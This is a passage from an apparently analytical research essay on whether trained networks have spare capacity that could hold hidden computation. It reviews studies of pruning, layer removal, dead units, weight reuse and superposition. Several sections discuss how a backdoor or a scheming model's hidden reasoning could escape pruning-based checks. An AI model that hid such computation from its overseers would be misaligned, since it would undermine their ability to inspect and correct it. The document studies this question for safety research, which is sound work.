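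The sample text also affects which languages compression harms. *M-Wanda* (2025) reports that perplexity in Llama models rose substantially between 45 and 50 per cent pruning, especially in underrepresented languages, but not in English when all the sample text was English. *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) reports that quantization can also give better results with sample text in another language, or in several languages, than with English text. A weight that seems spare on English text may therefore be useful for Swahili.

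Compression does not always harm rarer languages more. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) compared the damage to English and other languages in models that route each token through a few of many subnetworks, or experts. It found a reliable difference in only 9 of 40 comparisons. All nine were worse for the other languages, but eight came from a single task, and that task's design or the mostly English sample text might explain the result. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) reported that a Llama model with half its weights removed by Wanda kept 73 per cent of its score on a multilingual multiple-choice test and 66 per cent on the English equivalent. A Qwen model kept slightly more of its English score. These scores may understate what the models lost, since Wen and colleagues found that multiple-choice tests miss much of the damage.

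### Long reasoning after layer removal

An input can be rare or difficult without being both. Recalling the name of an obscure mineral takes one step, while a long calculation may consist entirely of familiar steps. Removing layers from language models particularly harms their ability to do long calculations.

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, removed layers from the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B. One of their methods, ShortGPT, removes the layers whose output most resembles their input. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, declined only gradually as they removed more layers. Accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems that can take thousands of tokens of reasoning, dropped sharply after they removed one layer and was close to zero once they had removed 10 per cent of the layers.

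The size of the drop varied with the removal method and the test conditions. With up to 8,192 tokens for reasoning, the model solved 45 per cent of the problems after losing one layer and 15 per cent after losing two, averaged over three removal methods. Removing one layer preserved most of the benefit of longer reasoning, but after two or three were removed, extra reasoning helped very little.

Wang and colleagues then tried to repair the models with further training on worked solutions. Updating all the weights on 10,000 examples improved the models that had lost two or three layers but left them far below the original, and the gap grew as the models reasoned for longer. A lighter method, which trains small added matrices on 1,000 examples, gave very uneven results. The best versions with two layers removed solved 17, 20 and 57 per cent of the AIME24 problems, depending on which layers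 were missing. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers used the same 30 problems to choose the training settings. They note that retraining on a much larger scale might restore abilities that fine-tuning did not.

Removing layers may impair long reasoning because those layers contained a special circuit for hard problems, or because they made every step slightly more reliable. Suppose a solution has 200 steps and every one must be right. If the original model gets each step right with a probability of 0.999, it solves 0.999²⁰⁰, or 82 per cent, of such problems. If pruning lowers this probability to 0.99, the model solves 13 per cent, although its accuracy on single-step questions falls only from 99.9 to 99.0 per cent. Pruning can therefore sharply reduce accuracy on long problems even if no part of the network is reserved for them.

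Real models can detect and correct mistakes, so their errors do not accumulate this simply. But pruning may impair correction too. The second model that Wang and colleagues tested, s1.1-7B, checked its work less than half as often after ShortGPT removed one layer. The share of Qwen3-8B's answers with repetitive loops rose from 10 per cent to 40 per cent with one layer removed and 100 per cent with two removed. Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the word-for-word loops, but many solutions still repeated the same reasoning without progress or reached wrong answers.

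Wang and colleagues also removed layers one at a time and found that almost every layer mattered for long reasoning. This is evidence against a special circuit in only a few layers and fits the idea that many layers each contribute a little. A more direct test would give the pruned model the original model's correct solution up to each step and measure how often it gets the next step right. Slightly lower accuracy at most steps would suggest that errors accumulate, rather than that a circuit is missing, which would be more likely if the model failed completely at a few steps of the same kind.

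Von Rad and colleagues provide evidence that depth itself matters. They compared two models made from Llama-3.1-8B, one by removing half the layers and the other by making the layers narrower, with both then retrained to imitate a larger model. The shallower model did slightly better on MMLU (61 per cent against 58) but solved only 30 per cent of a set of school maths problems, compared with 52 per cent for the narrower one. Layers that seem spare on a test of knowledge can evidently provide sequential steps that calculation needs, and considerable retraining may not make up for their loss.

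The sample text also affects which parts of a network look spare. ShortGPT ranked layers 20, 17 and 21 of Qwen3-8B as the least important when it used text from books, but layers 2, 3 and 1 when it used mathematics problems. Von Rad and colleagues found that using reasoning examples to help choose which weights to prune improved the pruned model's reasoning by up to 50 per cent in relative terms.

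### Why hidden computation could look removable too

The second step of the argument therefore needs a qualification. A successful compression experiment shows only that the network did not need the removed parts to keep its average performance on the test inputs. To show that it did not need them at all, an experimenter would have to test rare facts, less common languages and long problems separately, and look at the largest increases in loss as well as the mean. This distinction also matters for the third step, because overwriting a circuit that serves rare inputs raises the training loss, even if the increase is too small to show in a test average.

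The same weakness in testing could conceal a hidden computation, because any computation that affects the output only on unusual inputs will look like surplus if the test set lacks those inputs. For example, an engineer could prune the weight that carries Manoj and Blum's backdoor and see no rise in loss on ordinary inputs. A schemer's plan for a rare opportunity could be just as hard to detect by pruning and testing, although the repeated checking that Carlsmith describes would have to run on ordinary inputs too.

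## Layers and units that training leaves idle

Some parts of a network look surplus because training failed to use them, even though using them would have lowered the loss. The main examples are the later layers of deep transformers, which often change their input very little, and units that never become active. The third step of the argument is that gradient descent could have set the removed parts to anything without raising the loss. But if ordinary training has difficulty making a layer useful for the network's own task, it may have the same difficulty forming a hidden computation there.

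### Why later layers do less

A layer's update is the output it adds to the residual stream, and the stream's norm is its length as a vector. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) explains how repeatedly adding updates can leave later layers with little influence.

Most current language models rescale the stream to a standard length before each layer reads it, a design called pre-normalization. A layer therefore computes much the same update whether the stream is long or short. The model then adds this update to the original stream, which has not been rescaled. Unless the updates consistently cancel what is already there, the stream grows longer. If it starts with a norm of 1 and each layer adds an update of norm 1 at right angles to it, its norm after l layers is √(1 + l). The same update then turns the stream by a smaller angle:

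- at a norm of 1, arctan(1/1) = 45 degrees;
- at a norm of 10, arctan(1/10) ≈ 5.7 degrees.

In this example, the norm reaches 10 after 99 layers. The next layer would need an update ten times as large to turn the stream by 45 degrees. Because its input has a fixed length, the layer would normally need larger weights to produce that update, and weight decay discourages large weights.

Real models can partly avoid this problem. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) reports that deeper layers produce larger updates, probably because the model learns larger scaling factors in its normalization steps. But these factors are the same for every token, while the norm of the stream differs between tokens. When Figliolia and Millidge grouped tokens whose streams pointed in similar directions, norms within a group commonly ranged up to 20 to 30 per cent either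 side of the group's average. A layer can't detect these differences from its rescaled input, so it can only match its update to a typical norm.

### The curse of depth

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, call the weak contribution of later layers the "curse of depth". They removed one layer at a time from three language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and measured accuracy on MMLU. Removing an early layer often did serious damage, but many of the layers after the 18th could each be removed with little effect. This test probably overstates how idle the later layers are, because MMLU misses much of the damage that removing layers does to long reasoning.

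BERT-Large, an older model that normalizes the stream after each addition, showed the opposite pattern, with later layers mattering more. To check that normalization caused the difference, Sun and colleagues trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where they normalized the stream, and found the same contrast.

Sun and colleagues also analysed how a small change in the stream passes through a layer. The layer passes the change on unaltered and adds its own contribution, which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/σ, where σ² is the variance of the stream's values. When σ is large, the layer is close to an identity map, which passes on its input unchanged. The paper describes the growth of σ² with depth as exponential, but its result shows only that the growth is between linear and exponential, so the theory doesn't establish how quickly the contributions of later layers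 shrink.

Other experiments suggest that the problem worsens with depth. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) compared otherwise identical models with 12 to 32 layers and found that layers in the deeper models were less effective and more redundant. *LayerRoPE* (2026) tested models with up to 512 layers and found that those with ordinary pre-normalization stopped improving after 256 layers and got worse at 512. A 512-layer network can represent anything that a 256-layer network of the same width can, because its extra layers could add zero. The higher loss at 512 layers therefore points to a failure of training rather than a lack of capacity.

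### Getting more from the same layers

If better training methods can get more out of these layers, the layers had spare capacity. Sun and colleagues' remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalized input to layer l by 1/√l, which halves it at layer 4 and quarters it at layer 16. This slows the growth of the stream. In a 130-million-parameter model, the variance after the last layer reached about 25 instead of 175, and removing later layers did more damage than it did without the scaling. In a model with a billion parameters, perplexity fell from 17.02 to 15.71, which lowers the loss by 0.08 nats. With 7 billion parameters, the loss fell from 2.69 to 2.50.

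These gains partly reflect a weak baseline. In Sun and colleagues' two smallest models, smaller initial weights in some parts of each layer achieved 59 to 71 per cent of LayerNorm Scaling's reduction in loss. LayerNorm Scaling still beat a similar initialization by 0.11 nats in another model with a billion parameters.

Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, found much less benefit from LayerNorm Scaling. It lowered the loss of a 360-million-parameter model from 2.18 to 2.16 but raised that of a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 1.96 to 1.97. It also didn't make the models use their later layers more. The results may differ because Kapl and colleagues trained their larger model on about 235 tokens per weight, while Sun and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model on about three. The benefit may shrink when ordinary training has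 longer to make use of the layers.

Figliolia and Millidge's remedy, the norm-agnostic residual network (NAG), stores the residual stream's direction and norm separately, and each layer reads only the direction. NAG removes the part of a layer's update that points along the stream, rescales the rest to a fixed length and multiplies it by a strength a, which depends on the layer and its input. The update then turns the stream by an angle of arctan(a). If a is 0.2, the stream turns by about 11 degrees, whether the update comes from layer 4 or layer 40.

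Figliolia and Millidge compared NAG with ordinary transformers on 50 billion tokens of training text. Every model had about 900 million weights, of which about 150 million were active for each token, so the deeper models had to be narrower. They report the following reductions in training loss.

| Layers | Width of residual stream | Reduction in loss with NAG |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1,408 | 0.0118 |
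| 22 | 1,280 | 0.0189 |
| 28 | 1,120 | 0.0220 |
| 34 | 1,024 | 0.0219 |
| 40 | 928 | 0.0285 |

The reductions in loss are small. The largest lowers perplexity by about 2.8 per cent, if the loss is in nats. NAG also lets each layer adjust its strength to the input, which could help for reasons unrelated to the norm. But the benefit generally grew with depth, as the explanation based on norm growth predicts. With NAG, the total angle the stream turned through also rose roughly in proportion to the number of layers, while in ordinary transformers it rose more slowly.

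A separate comparison by AlxSp, in *NAG nanochat d64 checkpoints*, gave the opposite result. After about 10 billion tokens, a 64-layer NAG model had a loss of 0.759 bits per byte of text, slightly worse than the 0.750 of a matched ordinary model. This is only one comparison, and an earlier NAG run had failed because of a problem with the learned strengths, so the result may reflect details of the implementation. Still, it shows that NAG doesn't reliably lower the loss in deep models.

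### Growing a network during training

Kapl and colleagues studied a different way to make later layers useful, which keeps the final architecture the same. Training starts with a few layers. At intervals, the experimenters copy four layers from the middle of the network, insert the copies there and continue training until the network reaches its full depth. The copies can then learn to do different things from the originals. Kapl and colleagues tested an existing version of this method, MIDAS, and their own variant, LIDAS, which chooses the four layers slightly differently.

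The table compares their 1.7-billion-parameter models. The last two columns give the percentage of correct answers on arithmetic word problems and on simple synthetic reasoning tasks.

| Training | Loss on new text | Word problems | Reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full depth from the start | 1.96 | 13.8 | 34.8 |
| MIDAS | 1.97 | 16.1 | 40.9 |
| LIDAS | 1.96 | 18.6 | 47.3 |

Kapl and colleagues trained a small adapter for each layer to turn the residual stream into a prediction, to see where in the network the answers formed. On one reasoning task, the ordinary model was close to its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. Skipping late layers also did more damage to the grown models than to the ordinary one.

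Gradient descent had therefore left useful computation out of the ordinary model, although the architecture had room for it. But growing the network hardly changed the average loss, so this experiment doesn't show that the missing computation would have lowered the loss much. It does show that networks with the same design and almost the same loss can use their later layers quite differently. This somewhat supports the idea that a low loss doesn't fully determine what those layers compute, although the extra computation here was related to the task, since it helped with reasoning.

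### Many similar layers may each help a little

A layer that changes the stream only slightly may still be useful. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* that most layers reduce the loss by averaging out one another's errors. Suppose each of ℓ layers makes its own estimate of the change the stream needs, with an independent error of typical size s, and contributes 1/ℓ of that estimate. The error in the total is then about s/√ℓ. Close to the best prediction, the loss rises with the square of the error, so the depth-dependent part of the loss is proportional to 1/ℓ.

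Liu and colleagues fitted a formula to about 200 results from the Chinchilla models, a large set of language models that vary in size and amount of training data. The formula has separate terms for width, depth and data. The depth term was proportional to 1/ℓ^1.2, with an uncertainty of 0.3 in the exponent, which is consistent with averaging.

Liu and colleagues also considered gradual refinement, in which layers move smoothly towards the answer in small steps. To compare the explanations, they trained small networks with 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer network. When the larger network changed its representation smoothly from layer to layer, the exponent rose to about 3 once the small networks were well trained. When its layers were unrelated, the exponent stayed near 1, much closer to the figure for language models. They therefore favour averaging, although they acknowledge that another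 mechanism could produce the same pattern. *On residual network depth* supports averaging theoretically, with a formula showing that adding layers to a residual network is equivalent to enlarging an implicit collection of shallower networks.

Averaging would explain why individual layers look removable. If the depth term of the loss is 0.2 nats in a 32-layer model, removing one layer raises it to 0.2 × 32/31, or about 0.206, provided the others average as well as before. Removing any single layer would therefore barely raise the loss, but removing half of them would add 0.2 nats. If this account is right, the layers are not idle, and a hidden computation could not displace even one layer's estimate without raising the loss.

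Measurements of the stream partly support each account. If the norm-growth account is right, later layers should turn the stream less, and Sun and colleagues found this in their three large models. But in Pythia-410M, Liu and colleagues found that most middle layers turned the stream by similar small angles and changed its norm little. About 99.6 per cent of tokens followed this pattern, and the exceptions they checked were the first tokens of documents. The averaging account therefore seems to fit Pythia-410M better.

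Both accounts could be partly right. Liu and colleagues call averaging inefficient and suggest that new architectures might make better use of depth. A layer may therefore help a little while doing much less than it could.

### Units that never become active

The clearest cases of unused capacity are "dead" units. Many older networks use the ReLU activation function, which outputs its input z if z is positive and zero otherwise. Consider a unit that receives x from an earlier layer and contributes

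v × max(0, wx + b)

to the next. If x always lies between 0 and 1 in training, and w = 1 and b = −2, then wx + b always lies between −2 and −1 and the unit outputs zero. The slope of the loss with respect to w and b is zero because ReLU is flat for negative inputs. The slope with respect to v is also zero, because v multiplies an output of zero. An engineer can remove the unit, or set v to 100, without changing the loss. But gradient descent gets no signal to change any of the three weights, so the unit cannot learn. Weight decay won't revive it if it shrinks w and b in the same proportion, because their sum stays negative for every x in this range.

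The unit can start learning again if its inputs change, either because earlier layers have changed or because the training data contain a new kind of example. If x rises to 3, the unit outputs 1 and its weights begin to receive a signal. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) found that units inactive across a batch of 8,192 tokens could become active again. After a point early in training, however, unused units effectively stayed unused. This kind of inactivity is also one suggested cause of loss of plasticity, according to *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024).

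*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) examined the OPT models, which have between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. In some early layers of the largest model, more than 70 per cent of units were dead, meaning they never became active on a large and varied collection of text. Larger models had more dead units. Some of these units may still respond to very rare inputs.

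Most current language models use smoother activation functions, such as SiLU, which computes z/(1 + e^(−z)). At z = −2, its output is about −0.24 and its slope about −0.09, so a unit with a negative input still receives a training signal. At z = −10, the slope is about −0.0004 and the signal almost disappears. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found consistently few dead units in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models and suggested SiLU as the reason, but did not test this explanation. Phi-2 and OPT-6.7B had more dead units, mainly in their initial layers.

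Units can still die with SiLU. *Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026) found units that had effectively died in models using SwiGLU, which multiplies the output of a SiLU function by a second weighted sum. The cause was Muon, an increasingly popular optimizer for large language models. Muon rescales the update to a whole matrix of weights, but this doesn't guarantee that every unit gets a reasonable share. For example, suppose a matrix connects one input to four units. The updates (1, 0, 0, 0) and (½, ½, ½, ½) have the same length, but the first changes only one unit. A unit that gets a small update learns little and contributes little, so its later updates may also be small.

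Dewulf and colleagues define "dead" more broadly than in the ReLU example. They count any unit that persistently receives both a weak gradient signal and small updates, even if its output isn't exactly zero. They found such units in several publicly available models trained with Muon, mostly in early layers, but not in the small expert subnetworks that some of these models use.

A new optimizer, Aurora, makes updates more equal across units. It prevented units from dying in all the reported experiments and lowered the loss compared with Muon. A 1.1-billion-parameter model trained with Aurora also scored 9.1 percentage points higher on MMLU. The advantage over Muon grew as layers became wider, which suggests that Muon was leaving useful units idle. However, Aurora also changes the updates to units that were already active, so keeping other units from dying may account for only part of the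 gain.

### Removable parts that are hard to reach

An engineer can remove a dead unit, but gradient descent on the original data can't use it unless changes elsewhere in the network happen to alter the unit's inputs enough to activate it. An attacker who can edit the weights directly could make the unit usable by changing w or b. Someone who controls the training data could try adding examples that activate it, as Manoj and Blum's attacker does with an unused input coordinate.

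Weak later layers are harder to classify because they still receive gradients and usually contribute something. Training could add a hidden computation to such a layer, but an update of ordinary size from that layer would change the direction of the residual stream only slightly. That might be enough to send a faint signal that another layer had learned to recognise. Reversing the model's answer would generally take a larger update, and weight decay would work against the larger weights this requires.

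The gains from NAG and Aurora suggest that some idle layers and units could do useful work. But training that makes these parts easier for gradient descent to reach would also make them easier to use for the original task, so they might not stay free for a hidden computation.

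## Giving freed weights new work

Even when gradient descent can easily change a spare weight, the change may leave the network computing exactly the same function. Other changes alter what the network does on inputs that training never covered.

### Two kinds of degenerate direction

Suppose a network with two weights computes f(x) = a·b·x, and its task is to output x. The loss is zero whenever a·b = 1, so a = 4 and b = ¼ work as well as a = 1 and b = 1. Moving along the curve a·b = 1 is a degenerate direction, and the output stays equal to x for every possible input, including inputs that never appear in training. An engineer can save bits by fixing a at 1 and storing only b. But since the function is the same everywhere on the curve, changing the weights along it can't add a new computation.

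Suppose the model f(x₁, x₂) = m·x₁ + c·x₂ is trained to output x₁, and x₂ is zero in every training example, as in Manoj and Blum's backdoor. The weight c also gives a degenerate direction, but if c is 5, setting x₂ to 1 adds 5 to the output. The weight c can therefore be used for a new computation.

The local learning coefficient is the same in both examples, so to tell them apart an experimenter would have to move the weights along the free direction and check whether the output changes on unusual inputs.

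The weights of a large network can be changed along many curves like a·b = 1. For a ReLU unit, doubling the bias and all the weights leading into it doubles its output, and halving the weights leading out cancels this exactly. A network with a million hidden ReLU units can therefore be changed in a million independent ways without affecting any output.

*Squeeze-Release* (Denkin, Åkerholm and colleagues, 2026) calls a unit "dead-outgoing" if every weight leading out of it is zero. Like the weights that Vysogorets and Kempe counted, those leading into such a unit can't affect the network's output on their own. If training also gives the unit a non-zero outgoing weight, whatever it computes can reach the rest of the network. This raises the loss unless, on ordinary inputs, the unit stays inactive, its effect is harmless, or other parts of the network cancel that effect.

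### Packing four tasks into one network

*PackNet* (Mallya and Lazebnik, 2017) came close to directly testing whether freed weights can be reused for new tasks. It started with a VGG-16 already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, then added new tasks to it.

1. In each layer, they set the smallest 50 or 75 per cent of the weights to zero and retrained the others on ImageNet for ten passes through the data.
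2. They froze the surviving weights.
3. They trained the zeroed weights on a new task, while the frozen weights continued to contribute to the calculation.
4. They set 75 per cent of the new task's weights to zero, retrained the rest, froze them and used the zeroed weights for the next task.

The added tasks were to identify 200 species of bird, 196 models of car and 102 kinds of flower. Each task had its own output layer. The table shows the percentage of test images that each version misclassified. Results for the added tasks are averages over every order in which the tasks could be added.

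| Task | Only a new output layer | Packed, ImageNet pruned by 50% | Packed, ImageNet pruned by 75% | Separate network for each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 28.42 | 29.33 | 30.87 | 28.42 |
| Birds | 36.76 | 25.72 | 24.95 | 22.57 |
| Cars | 56.42 | 18.08 | 15.75 | 13.97 |
| Flowers | 20.50 | 10.09 | 9.75 | 8.65 |

The freed weights clearly helped with the added tasks. With 75 per cent pruning, error on each added task was 1.1 to 2.4 percentage points higher than with a separate network, and far lower than when only the output layer was new. Pruning the ImageNet network by 75 instead of 50 per cent raised its ImageNet error by another 1.5 points but freed more weights for the other tasks.

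The next table shows how many of the network's 134 million weights, not counting the output layers, each task holds under this procedure.

| Weights held by | ImageNet pruned by 50% | ImageNet pruned by 75% |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 67.0 million (50.0%) | 33.5 million (25.0%) |
| First added task | 16.8 million (12.5%) | 25.1 million (18.8%) |
| Second added task | 12.6 million (9.4%) | 18.8 million (14.1%) |
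| Available to the third added task | 37.7 million (28.1%) | 56.5 million (42.2%) |

If the experimenters also prune 75 per cent of the weights trained for the third added task, that task keeps 7.0 or 10.5 per cent of the network's weights, and the pruned ones are free again.

Each new task uses more weights than its own share, because it also uses all the weights frozen for earlier tasks. In one test, Mallya and Lazebnik pruned the first added task by 90 per cent, leaving it 5 per cent of the network. The error on cars rose from 15.75 to 17.84 per cent, and the errors on birds and flowers rose by less than a percentage point. A new task can evidently need few weights of its own if it resembles what the network already does. A hidden computation might also need few if it could reuse a model's general reasoning.

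The spare capacity ran out gradually as tasks were added. In the network pruned by 50 per cent after training on ImageNet, the error on cars was 16.0 per cent when cars were the first task added, 18.3 per cent when they were the second and 19.9 per cent when they were the third.

The method also worked with a much larger added task and with more compact networks. After 75 per cent pruning, VGG-16 learned to classify scenes from 1.8 million photographs with an error of 47.0 per cent, compared with 46.4 per cent for a separate network. DenseNet-121 has only about 9 million weights, yet pruning it by 50 per cent and retraining raised its ImageNet error by 0.04 points.

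### What the packed network needed

The surviving weights needed further training to repair most of the damage from pruning, so these results do not show that half of the original VGG-16 was free. Mallya and Lazebnik created the free space deliberately, which ordinary training does not do.

They also froze the old weights. For comparison, they tried a method that trains the shared weights on new tasks and is designed to preserve the network's earlier answers without using the old training images. Adding the same three tasks this way raised the ImageNet error by almost 11 points, to 39.23 per cent. Each new task also had its own labelled examples and its own loss, which gave gradient descent a signal for training the freed weights.

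The most important condition for hidden computation is the mask. The user of the packed network must choose a task, and the mask then switches off all the weights that belong to later tasks. When the network classifies ImageNet photographs, the weights for birds, cars and flowers are inactive. The ImageNet errors in the table don't measure how well the network would do with all its weights active.

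Suppose a ReLU unit keeps a weight of 1 on input x₁ for the ImageNet task, and a later task sets the freed weight on input x₂ to −2. For an ImageNet photograph with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the unit should output 3, but without the mask it outputs 3 − 2 = 1. Later layers can't undo the change from this output alone, because a photograph with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 also gives 1. Mallya and Lazebnik note that, for this reason, their method can't perform all its tasks simultaneously.

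The mask takes up only about 34 megabytes for a 537-megabyte network, because with four tasks, two bits per weight are enough to record which task first used that weight. But an ordinary model would have no operator to apply a mask, so a hidden computation would have to run alongside the task without disturbing it, or the network would have to learn to switch the computation on and off.

Mallya and Lazebnik also tried freeing whole filters, each of which produces one output channel. This allows the tasks to run at the same time, because setting every connection from a new filter to an old one to zero keeps the new filters from affecting the old ones' outputs. But they could remove only about 30 per cent of the filters without substantially reducing ImageNet accuracy, and 3,730 of the 4,000 removed filters came from the last few layers. This left little free space in the early layers, where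 new tasks needed it most. The error on birds was 35.7 per cent, barely better than with only a new output layer, compared with 24.2 per cent when they freed individual weights.

Two tasks can share a network without a mask if training includes both from the start. Mallya and Lazebnik report results for a VGG-16 that other researchers had trained jointly on ImageNet and the scene photographs. Its error on scenes was 46.0 per cent, slightly lower than a separate network's, but its ImageNet error was 33.5 per cent instead of 28.4. Mallya and Lazebnik attribute the higher ImageNet error partly to the difficulty of balancing two datasets, so the increase may overstate how much the tasks compete for capacity.

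Later methods also select one task or model at a time. *Superposition of many models into one* (Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues, 2019) stores many models in a single set of weights and retrieves them individually. It reports that each model could be trained for thousands of steps without significantly disturbing the others, and describes the method as using spare capacity during training instead of shrinking the network afterwards. *Pruned Adaptation Modules* (2026) gives each new task a small pruned module and selects one when the network is used.

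Mallya and Lazebnik tested only image classifiers. Researchers could prune a language model, train the freed weights on random facts, and then compare the loss on ordinary text with those weights active and with them masked out. The difference would show how much the new material interferes with the model's normal work. This would come closer to measuring usable slack, although the researchers would still have created the free space themselves by pruning.

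### Returning pruned weights to training

Denkin and colleagues also put pruned weights back to work, but on the original task. Their purpose was to make networks smaller, and each cycle of their method has four steps:

1. prune the least important weights;
2. "squeeze" the network by removing units that have become redundant, without changing its outputs;
3. "release" the zeros that remain by replacing them with small random values;
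4. train the whole network again.

They compared this with a baseline that pruned and retrained repeatedly without squeezing the network or releasing its zeros between cycles. They removed the baseline's redundant units once, at the end. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, an image classifier with 27.8 million weights, the baseline could continue for only 3.6 cycles on average and left 10.0 million weights. The full method reached the researchers' limit of 100 cycles and left 1.9 million. Accuracy was similar, at 90.8 per cent for the baseline and 90.3 per cent for the full method.

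Denkin and colleagues conclude that training used the released positions. They call release the only difference between the two procedures, but the baseline also omitted the squeezing step during the cycles, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of release. Still, the result makes it likely that gradient descent can reuse many positions that pruning has emptied. A hidden computation in those positions would then have to compete with the original task for them.

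Whole units may make up little of the space that pruning frees. Denkin and colleagues pruned 82 per cent of the weights in a vision transformer with 22.1 million weights, then removed every redundant unit, attention head and block they could. The network shrank by only 12 per cent, to 19.4 million weights, of which about 15.5 million were zeros scattered among weights that the network still used. New values in these positions would generally change the outputs of units that the task uses, which is the problem PackNet's mask solves. The result comes from a single run, and they did not test the release step on a transformer.

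### Sharing units between computations

A new computation may not need idle units, because several computations can share the same ones. In superposition, a network represents or computes more features than it has units. A feature is a property of the input, such as whether a text is in French. Superposition works if only a few features are active at once, but features that share units interfere with one another.

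Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied a simple task: for every pair of features, decide whether both are active. If each feature is 1 when active and 0 otherwise, a single ReLU unit can do this for features A and B by computing

max(0, A + B − 1).

With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, so this approach needs 499,500 units. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each unit to a random set of features. To find out whether A and B are both active, they average the outputs of all units that read both. The input to such a unit is

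(A + B − 1) + (the sum of the other features it reads).

The last term is the interference. Suppose 20 units read both A and B, and one of them also reads C. If A and C are active but B is not, that unit outputs 1 and the others output 0, so the average is 0.05 instead of 0. If all three features are active, the average is 1.05 instead of 1. Rounding gives the right answer in both cases. But if many features are active at once, the interference can grow large enough to make the rounded answer wrong.

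In this construction, the error is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of units, so halving it takes about four times as many units. The number of units needed for a given error grows much more slowly than the number of pairs. Hänni and colleagues also add layers that reduce errors, and argue that a deep network of width D can then imitate a logical circuit about D^1.5 wide, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 10,000 units per layer, that would be about a million logical operations per layer.

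These formulas describe how the requirements grow, but they give little information about networks of realistic size. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of this research, notes that one of the factors they omit is the eighth power of a logarithm. For a million features, that factor alone is about 25 billion. The survey also describes the argument for deep networks as a proof sketch.

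### How many features the weights can compute

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) gives limits that apply however a network shares its units. The basic argument is a count of possible tasks. Suppose one network design must be able to rearrange 1,000 features into any order, depending on how its weights are set. There are 1,000! possible orders, and each needs its own setting of the weights, so the weights must hold at least log₂(1,000!), or about 8,530 bits, which is 8.5 bits per feature. With a million features, the minimum is about 18.5 bits per feature.

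In general, computing m features in this way takes at least on the order of m·log m bits. The lower bound has the same form for computing any chosen list of m pairs, and it still holds if the network makes mistakes on a limited share of inputs. Adler and Shavit give a construction that uses on the order of m·(log m)² weights, so the upper bound is close to the lower one.

The limits depend more on the number of weights than on the number of units. A layer that connects n units to n others has n² weights, and a network with a fixed number of such layers and a fixed number of bits per weight can compute at most about n²/log n features. It can represent many more, because the number of features that n units can represent may grow exponentially with n. A network that can easily represent another signal may therefore have little capacity left to compute with it.

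The bound applies to a design that must be able to handle every task of a given type. As the survey notes, it doesn't limit a network that performs one particular task, which may have a much shorter description. For example, the task of leaving 1,000 features in their original order takes almost no information to describe. An engineer therefore can't use the bound to determine how much room a particular trained network has left. Adler and Shavit suggest that the bound limits how far models can be compressed, but the survey adds that this would hold for a real model only if its task met the theorem's assumptions.

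*The Ball and the Box* (2026) reports that, under certain conditions, detecting whether several features are all active takes no more capacity than detecting the features themselves. This is consistent with Adler and Shavit's bound, because the 2026 result concerns how many features fit in a layer of fixed width, while their bound is on the number of bits needed to specify which computations to perform.

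### A worked case of interference

A scheming model's private reasoning would probably take several steps, so the capacity for small multi-layer circuits matters more than the capacity for single logical operations. In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel proposed that the number of small networks that fit inside a large one depends on their total number of weights, not units. Their calculation of errors across several layers was wrong, and *Circuits in Superposition 2* corrects it with a new construction.

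Suppose a network with D units per layer contains T small circuits, each d units wide, and that only z of them are active on any input. The typical error in an active circuit at layer l, from the second layer onwards, is about

√((l − 1)·z·T·d²/D²),

leaving out constants. This error arises in two stages. Active circuits share units with idle ones, so some of their signal leaks into the idle circuits. In the next layer, the idle circuits' weights act on the leaked signal and pass part of it back to the active circuits as noise. The formula therefore includes the total number of circuits as well as the number in use.

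A network with 10,000 units per layer can fit 1,000 circuits, each 10 units wide, if no two circuits share a unit. The table shows what happens when the network holds more circuits than that, assuming two are active at a time and a circuit's correct signals have a size of about 1.

| Circuits | Share of the network's weights they would take up separately | Typical error at layer 2 | Typical error at layer 10 |
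|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.2% | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 5,000 | 0.5% | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 50,000 | 5% | 0.32 | 0.95 |

Sharing lets the network hold five times as many circuits with an error of 0.1 at layer 2. Keeping the error that low at layer 10 would limit the network to about 560 circuits, fewer than it could hold without sharing. Long computations may therefore gain little from superposition unless the network corrects errors as it goes.

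Adding one more circuit to the 5,000 raises the error at layer 2 from 0.1 to about 0.10001. In this construction, the added circuit contributes to the noise even when it is idle, because its weights are still there. A hidden circuit that activated only in rare situations would therefore slightly disturb the circuits that serve the task the rest of the time. But the formula describes an average, and training might place the circuit where it disturbs them less.

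*Rotations in Superposition* tests the construction by hand-setting a network's weights to perform many small rotations. According to a comment under the post, the method works when T·(d/D)² is below 0.004, where T is the number of circuits, d is the width of each circuit and D is the width of the network. This leaves little room for superposition in networks small enough to run on a laptop. At that threshold, sharing units fits more circuits than giving each circuit its own only if the network is more than 250 times as wide as each circuit. In the worked example, the network is 1,000 times as wide as each circuit, so up to 4,000 circuits would fit.

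### Whether training finds shared solutions

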